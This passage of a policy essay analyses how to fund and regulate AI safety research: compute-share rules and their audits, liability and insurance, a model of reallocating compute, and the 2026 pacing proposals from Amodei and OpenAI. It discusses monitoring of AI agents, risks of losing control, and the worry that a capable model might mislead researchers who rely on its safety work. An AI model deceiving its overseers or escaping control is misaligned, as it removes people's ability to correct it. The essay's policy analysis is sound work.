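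*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a higher figure with a different model. In that model, a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid even a risk of about 1 percent. But this figure assumes that the spending would make AI completely safe, while Jones treats its effectiveness as uncertain.

One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post summarising Jones's paper, concludes from such figures that spending is more than a thousand times too low. That now looks exaggerated, since Anthropic's safety compute alone is about 1/180 of $290 billion, but the gap is still enormous. However, Jones's figure covers anything that reduces the danger, which could include research, vaccine stockpiles and better computer security. His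 estimate is a strong reason to look for more safety projects worth funding, but it can't show that safety researchers could use $290 billion well.

### Grants and public compute

A grant can pay for research that a developer neglects because its rivals would copy the results. Grants also bring people into the field, some of whom developers later hire. Myers's study of biomedical grants suggests that funding a topic draws researchers to it, though getting established researchers to switch topics is expensive.

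The main weakness is access to the most dangerous models. At $2.50 an hour for an advanced chip, $1 million rents about 45 chips for a year. That is enough to study a small model that anyone can download, but companies keep the most dangerous models in-house, often before release. Public computing centres help with the cost of chips, and the United States has a pilot programme for this, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. But a university with plenty of chips would still need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and grant funding would not oblige the developer to adopt the university's findings.

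### Prizes and purchase commitments

A prize pays only for success, so the funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed. A team with a one-in-ten chance of winning $10 million might spend up to $1 million trying. SafeBench, a competition for new tests of AI safety, offered prizes of $50,000 and $20,000. Those sums might reward a few months of a small team's work, but they wouldn't pay for large experiments.

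In a purchase commitment, a government or donor promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or isn't made in large quantities. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies had already developed most of the science, so the money probably did more to expand production than to create new vaccines. A government could make a similar promise for a tool that detects when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, which would give start-ups a customer even if the large developers weren't interested.

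Both methods require the funder to define success beforehand. A clinical trial can show whether a vaccine prevents pneumonia, but a test of an AI model shows only how it behaves in the test, and a team that knows which test decides the prize can train a model to pass it. The methods therefore work better for narrow problems, such as stopping a model from leaking passwords, than for determining whether a very capable model will stay under control.

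### Required spending shares

A law could require developers to use a minimum share of their research compute for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as saying that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips are expensive and hard to hide, and computers can log every job they run. The Institute for Progress proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and create incentives to move resources out of them only once a developer crosses a threshold.

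Counting a company's chips is much easier than determining what they were used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log its computing jobs, sort them into capability and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category, and an independent auditor would check it. They acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic version, but they think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

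If the 6 percent refers to all compute, it is more than safety research gets today, since 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute is only about 4 percent of its total compute. An auditor could then catch a company that claimed to use a third of its research compute for safety when it really used 6 percent, but couldn't tell whether a company had cut its safety work by half.

A company could also meet a required minimum share of compute for safety without learning anything, for example by running the same test a million times. A minimum share works best for a developer that has good safety projects but too little compute to run them, as OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently did.

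### When safety work also raises capability

Anthropic could count mixed work as capability research in its figure for July because it gained nothing by reporting a high one. A required minimum share for safety would give developers a reason to count that work as safety research instead. If 6 percent of a developer's research compute went to work that only improves safety, and 27 percent to work that improves both safety and capability, the developer could report 33 percent without changing how it uses its compute.

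Dean and Larsen would close this loophole by counting any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, supports a strict rule because it found that some popular safety tests mostly tracked general capability. It also found that more capable models tended to score higher on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, so by that measure they were less safe. Funders who want to avoid paying for capability by accident could therefore choose problems that don't go away as models improve.

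Defenders of mixed work reply that developers adopt the safety methods that improve their products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread through the industry partly because it made models easier to sell. A method that only made models safer might go unused unless a law required it. This is a good reason to do mixed work but a weaker reason to subsidise it, since developers already have a commercial incentive to fund it. For a funder, whether a project would have gone ahead without the money matters more than whether it is purely about safety.

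Spillovers also make it harder to set the right share. In Gan's simulations, a regulator loses little by fixing the shares of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works, if the research doesn't also advance capability. If it does, some of the safety budget makes dangerous models arrive sooner, and a share that looked prudent may prove too high or too low.

### Liability

Liability gives developers a reason to take precautions, and some evidence indicates that it also encourages safer inventions. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied US states that limited what patients could win from doctors in malpractice cases. Inventors then patented fewer medical devices, which suggests that the risk of lawsuits had made doctors want safer equipment.

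Liability gives developers less reason to fund safety research than to take precautions. Suppose a new method of monitoring agents would cost $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $60 million in expected damages. Together they would save $300 million, so the research is worth doing. But a developer that paid for it alone would spend $100 million to save $60 million, while its rivals copied the method for free. Each would wait for another to go first, even if courts made all five pay for all the harm they caused.

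Malpractice is also common enough for doctors and courts to learn from past cases. An AI catastrophe might be the first of its kind, and the threat of a lawsuit will not deter a developer that thinks such a catastrophe is unlikely.

### When insurers really reduce risk

Insurance can make developers less careful. A developer that could spend $30 million on tests to prevent $100 million of expected harm would run them if it had to pay for all the harm. If an insurer pays instead and charges every developer the same premium, the tests save the developer nothing, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer that can see whether the developer ran the tests can solve this by offering, say, $50 million off the premium if it did.

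Trout gives examples of insurers that have audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for research. Others have set premiums too low to win business, or have encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. He concludes that insurers reduce harm overall only if companies were taking too little care to begin with, and if the insurer can prevent more losses than its cover causes by making customers careless.

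The first condition points to rare catastrophes that hurt third parties, because customers already punish a company for everyday faults. Overconfidence is also more likely to mislead a young company about an accident that has never happened. A disaster at one developer would damage every developer's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged the whole nuclear industry's, yet each developer counts only its own loss.

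The second condition depends on who sells the insurance. When many insurers compete, none wants to pay for research that would also reduce its rivals' claims. Trout favours a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual, meaning one owned by its policyholders. In the monitoring example, a mutual that covered all five developers would save $300 million in claims by spending $100 million, so it would fund the research. Developers would also have reason to watch one another, since all of them would pay for an accident at any of them.

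Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear on its own. He wants a law that requires developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The law would also bar them from using an insurer they own outright, because they would still bear the risk themselves. He thinks a broad requirement covering routine harms would work less well. He says his employer, which insures AI, didn't fund the research.

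His proposal is the most promising way to make liability pay for shared research, but it has two problems. The insurer would have to tell careful developers from careless ones before any catastrophe had occurred. It would also have a financial reason to prevent losses only up to the policy limit. If the limit were $20 billion and an accident did $200 billion of damage, the insurer would bear a tenth of the cost, and insurance could not cover human extinction because no insurer would survive to pay.

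### Is money or people the tighter limit?

More chips would help safety researchers only as far as they had ideas to test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

*(labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45*

The exponents are for AI research in general, and nobody has estimated them for safety research. If they were similar, a developer that raised safety's share of its research compute from 6 percent to a third, about 5.5 times as much, would slightly more than double its rate of progress on safety with the same staff. To make progress 5.5 times as fast, it would also need 5.5 times as many safety staff. For the four companies, that would mean going from 373 people, by Glass.ai's count, to about 2,000.

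Safety research at the leading developers is probably limited more by a shortage of skilled people than by money. A developer with tens of billions of dollars can order chips, but training a good researcher takes years. It could fill safety roles faster by moving its capability researchers, who already know the models, but it would lose their work on the next product. University researchers are more likely to be short of compute and access to models.

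Automated safety research would ease the limit set by the number of researchers, because AI agents can supply the labour and run on the same chips as the experiments. OpenAI had planned for its Superalignment team to build an automated researcher for this reason. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. If his reading of the 12 percent figure is correct, safety already makes up a larger share of the company's automated research than of the rest of its research.

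People would still have to check the results. According to Business Today, agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and from these Anthropic's monitoring systems sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Those reviewers look for forbidden actions, but judging whether an agent's research is correct takes longer and requires more expertise. If agents produced 100 promising safety results a week and staff could check only 10, doubling the number of agents would only increase the number of unchecked results.

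Much safety research consists of smaller tasks whose results are easier to check than to produce. One such task is finding a prompt that makes a model break its rules, which a reviewer can check by trying the prompt. Extra compute should speed up this kind of work first, while questions about whether a model is hiding its intentions would still depend on a few hundred experts. Some critics think automated safety research can't work at all. They argue that a weak model couldn't solve the hard problems, and that a model strong enough to solve them might already be beyond control and could mislead the people who rely on its answers. This argument is most persuasive for the hardest problems.

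## Can safety research grow without halting progress, and who would pay?

A developer that wants more compute for safety research has to order chips more than a year ahead or take them from another use. Taking them from customers would make its service slower or more expensive, and taking them from capability research would delay its next models. Gan compares these two sources of chips in a model of a single developer.

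At the start, the developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Over 18 months, its AI advances from taking over the company's programming to outperforming the best human experts. If nothing changes, there is a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of the AI in that time. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured the real risk.

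The danger in any month is

*danger = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)*

where *h* is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use for a month, since it gets repeated chances to escape control. *k* is the danger of each step up in ability, however long the step takes, and *S* is the safety knowledge that researchers have built up. Each rise of 0.69 in *S* halves the danger from then on. Half of the initial learning needs no compute of its own, such as what staff learn by watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

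### What the extra safety compute buys

Gan asks how far the risk could fall if customers gave up 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Gan assumes the value of the service grows with the square root of the compute behind it, so a loss of that size would correspond to a 22 percent cut in customers' compute. Moving that compute to safety would almost triple the amount available for it.

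| Who gives up compute | Research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | None |
| Customers, by a constant amount | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
| Customers, mostly early | 50% | Over a third at first, later 5% | The rest | 51% | None |
| Research, by a constant amount | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

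The last row applies only if customers can't use the compute that research no longer needs once development is finished.

If safety research uses compute that would otherwise serve customers, every new capability still arrives on its original date. Doing most of the research early lowers the risk further, because findings from the first months protect against all later danger, and three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of development. Customers also lose less early on, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models.

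### Why it matters what happens when development finishes

Slowing capability research delays each new capability, so safety researchers have learned more by the time they face it. Near the constant customer-funded policy in the table, a percentage point of compute taken from capability research therefore reduces the danger 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

But a delay can also hurt customers. In Gan's main case, capability research ends when development does, and its compute goes to customers, whose share rises to 95 percent. Slowing capability research delays both this increase and the better models. In this case, for the same loss of service, taking compute from capability research reduces the danger about a quarter less than taking it from customers, so the compute for safety research should come from the customers' share.

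If the compute freed when development ends can't serve customers, perhaps because the developer built it for training, customers gain much less from an early finish. Taking compute from research then reduces the danger about a third more than taking it from customer service, for the same loss of service. The two sources are equally good if customers can use a little under two thirds of all compute after development ends.

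The answer also depends on how much of the compute research already has. If research has 50 percent, losing one percentage point delays the finish by about 3.3 days. At 65 percent, the delay is about 2.7 days, because one point is a smaller part of the research budget. Customers also have less compute when research has more, so each point they lose hurts them more. Once research has more than 64 percent, taking compute from it does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use everything research frees.

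Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research, because paying customers account for so little of its compute spending. But the rest of that spending includes free users and safety research. Without them, it could be as low as 62 percent of the total, so either capability research or paying customers could be the cheaper source of compute for Anthropic. Gan cites an estimate that research took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, which would make customers the cheaper source there, provided the freed compute could be used.

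Anthropic has begun to move people as well. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from capability work to compliance, safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. This is a large transfer compared with the 119 full-time safety staff Glass.ai had counted at the company, although not all of the new jobs are in safety research.

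### How far the results can be trusted

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint, and its percentages depend on choices that other economists might make differently. Safety work should draw its resources from research in more cases if the value of extra service fell off faster than the square root implies, and in fewer if it fell off more slowly. The comparison between research and customer service as sources doesn't depend on the assumed starting risk of 75 percent. With a starting risk of 25 percent, early safety work that draws on customer service lowers the risk to 14 percent, and customer service is still the better source in the main case.

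The model's most optimistic assumption is that the danger ends when development does. In one version where the danger continues, the same sacrifice by customers leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The model also represents rival developers only by limiting any delay to 12 months, so the results can't show whether rivals would speed up, slow down or take the developer's customers.

The model also doesn't include prices, so it can show how much service customers lose, but not whether customers would pay through higher bills or shareholders through lower profits. A developer whose customers want more compute than it can supply, as Anthropic's do, can probably pass on much of the cost by raising prices.

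### When slower progress adds danger

Slowing down can also make a catastrophe more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), whose division of risk Gan uses, show that faster technological progress can lower the total risk if standing still is dangerous. For example, the world might have models that can help design a virus but not yet the better models that could quickly design a vaccine. Every month in that position carries some risk, and faster progress means fewer such months.

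Suppose each month of development carries a 1 percent risk, and gains in ability add another 10 percent in total, however fast they come. Adding these up, which slightly overstates the total, gives 28 percent for 18 months and 46 percent for 36 months. Slower progress is therefore worse unless the extra time makes AI safer. If safety research halved the risk throughout the 36 months, the total would be 23 percent, and going slowly would be better.

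The disagreement is therefore largely about how much safety researchers would learn. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of more time to learn is more than five times the harm from longer exposure. But Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another AI Futures Project figure, that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would by itself increase the danger.

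Trammell and Aschenbrenner study only how fast technology advances, but a developer can also change what it works on. If customers fund the extra safety research, it does not delay capabilities or prolong any dangerous period. Their argument is a good reason to be careful about delays, but it is not an objection to spending more on safety.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that the government require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for outside customers and another for safety research. Developers could use the rest for capability research. A customer minimum of 100 percent would stop capability research and require developers to leave idle any chips their customers didn't use.

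In Gan's example, a law that reserved 60 percent of compute for customers and 15 percent for safety would cut capability research's share from 50 to 25 percent. Progress would at first be 29 percent slower, but the finish would come only 4.1 months later. Compute doubles every six months, so after half a year the 25 percent share would be as large as the 50 percent share was at the start. To slow research for longer, the government would have to keep raising the minimum shares or limit the growth in total compute.

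Inspectors could check the shares with the kind of computing logs Dean and Larsen propose. A developer might still fill its customer quota by selling cheap compute to a friendly company that did capability research for it. The developer could also label product testing as safety work. The AI Futures Project would ideally make the safety research transparent, which would help outsiders judge whether it is really safety research and let rivals use the results.

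According to Gan, the project also proposes restricting which models a developer may use for research and capping the risk in any month. A cap targets the danger directly, but a low monthly risk can still add up. A 75 percent risk over 18 months is equivalent to about 7.4 percent a month. A cap of 1 percent a month would allow a total risk of 17 percent over 18 months and 45 percent over five years. Nobody can measure such a risk either, so a developer that wanted to go faster could produce a lower estimate.

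### Amodei's waiting period

In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside experts would test each model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, and for the risk of losing control of it. The government could then block an unsafe release.

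Amodei went further on 30 November, in the essay that also announced Anthropic's training delay. Under his proposal, developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and companies would have to let in the embedded evaluators he had called for in September. The government could block training and internal use as well as sales. WPXI reports that the fourth of his five principles is a speed limit on AI that helps build AI, and that the fifth would stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

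Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Customers and safety researchers could use the new model in the meantime, so safety researchers would have a better assistant than capability researchers. The wait would not free any compute, since capability researchers could keep working with the previous model.

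A wait of fixed length slows research more when AI is improving quickly. If models became twice as productive at research every year, a 75-day-old model would be about 13 percent less productive than the newest one. If their productivity doubled every 75 days, the older model would be half as productive. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from speeding up out of control.

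Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining adds only two or three days in his model, because other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. These estimates are all middle values from wide ranges.

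The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could release ten small upgrades instead of one large one and argue that none counted. An evaluator inside the company could check which model each research job used, but would need a clear rule for when the wait starts. Also, if a company sold its new model immediately, a Chinese developer might buy access and use it for research before the company itself could.

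Risk assessments are easier to game. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a determined company would find hard to satisfy on paper. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Amodei's framework offers some protection because companies would still be liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they had followed the rules. States could also set stricter requirements than the federal law.

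### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied a few hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. At the first threshold, the main condition would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

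OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that a model gave to each word that actually came next, then

*perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)*

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half would reduce its perplexity to 2. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that much of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so a shared measure of prediction would let developers compare their progress. OpenAI has begun to publish its own figures, even though they help competitors see where it stands.

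Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is harder to dispute than a written risk assessment, but it has weaknesses as a basis for regulation. The result depends on the text, so an inspector would need passages that no developer had trained on. It also depends on how a model divides text into pieces, which differs between companies. More seriously, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, and American developers now use a large part of their compute for such training. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a far more dangerous model. OpenAI would use other tests alongside perplexity, which would help if they covered the abilities that reinforcement learning adds.

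The proposal would not slow anything yet, because it contains no threshold, date or enforcement agency. Altman calls it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI has taken a more definite step by itself. In September, Altman said it now prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning it expects to substantially raise a model's capabilities (Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*). An outside evaluator could compare these arguments with what happened in training, if OpenAI allowed it.

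The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum share of compute for safety, but Amodei and OpenAI do not. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would let companies decide whether the compute and staff they moved out of dangerous automated research went to new applications or to safety.

### Who would write the rules?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, thinks such laws would let the largest developers write the rules and keep others out, because only the largest can afford "armies of lawyers". He also objects, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI behave but not how to restrain the officials who could shut it down.

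The risk of regulatory capture differs between the proposals. Fixed costs favour large companies, but a required minimum share of compute scales with company size. A waiting period could hurt the leader most. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a law written the same way would give followers time to catch up. Incumbents would have more influence over less visible decisions, such as who gets a licence to test models and which tests count.

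Regulators could also make mistakes. Amodei accepts in his June essay that they often lack the information to weigh complicated economic choices, and that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He wants regulators to be able to block models only for specific risks, and he wants the process protected from political favouritism. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but he would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to judge their own work.

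A regulator makes fewer judgements if a rule is based on something it can count, such as a share of compute or days of waiting. It can check compliance without knowing how dangerous a model is, but because the rule doesn't take danger into account, it also slows harmless research. Capability thresholds and risk ceilings could avoid slowing harmless research, but they depend on tests that may be wrong.

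### What a delay would cost

People would also wait longer for the benefits of AI. Suppose that AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A four-month delay, about what Lifland expects from the waiting period, would lead to roughly 330,000 more deaths. If the wait also lowered by 1 in 20,000 the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, it would save 400,000 lives on average. A small reduction in risk could therefore justify the delay, but if safety researchers learned nothing during the wait, it would only do harm.

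Governments could recover some of the lost time by speeding up drug approval. According to Amodei, new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get approved. He wants regulators to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments once the simulations prove reliable. For a new treatment, saving even one year would more than make up for the four-month delay.

### Is pacing too little?

Other critics think these proposals would barely reduce the danger. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85, when the driver needs to stop. He imagines six more generations of Claude before AI becomes extremely capable. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks,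 but Lifland's lower estimates suggest the real delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait.

Gan's figures give these critics some support. Even the best policy in the table leaves a 51 percent chance of catastrophe. If customers gave up 69 percent of their service instead of 11.5 percent, and the developer also slowed its research, the risk would still be between 14 and 21 percent, depending on whether customers could use the freed compute. If the starting assumptions are close to right, reallocating compute would greatly reduce the danger but would not make it "very small", which is what Amodei thinks the right choices can achieve.

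Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong.
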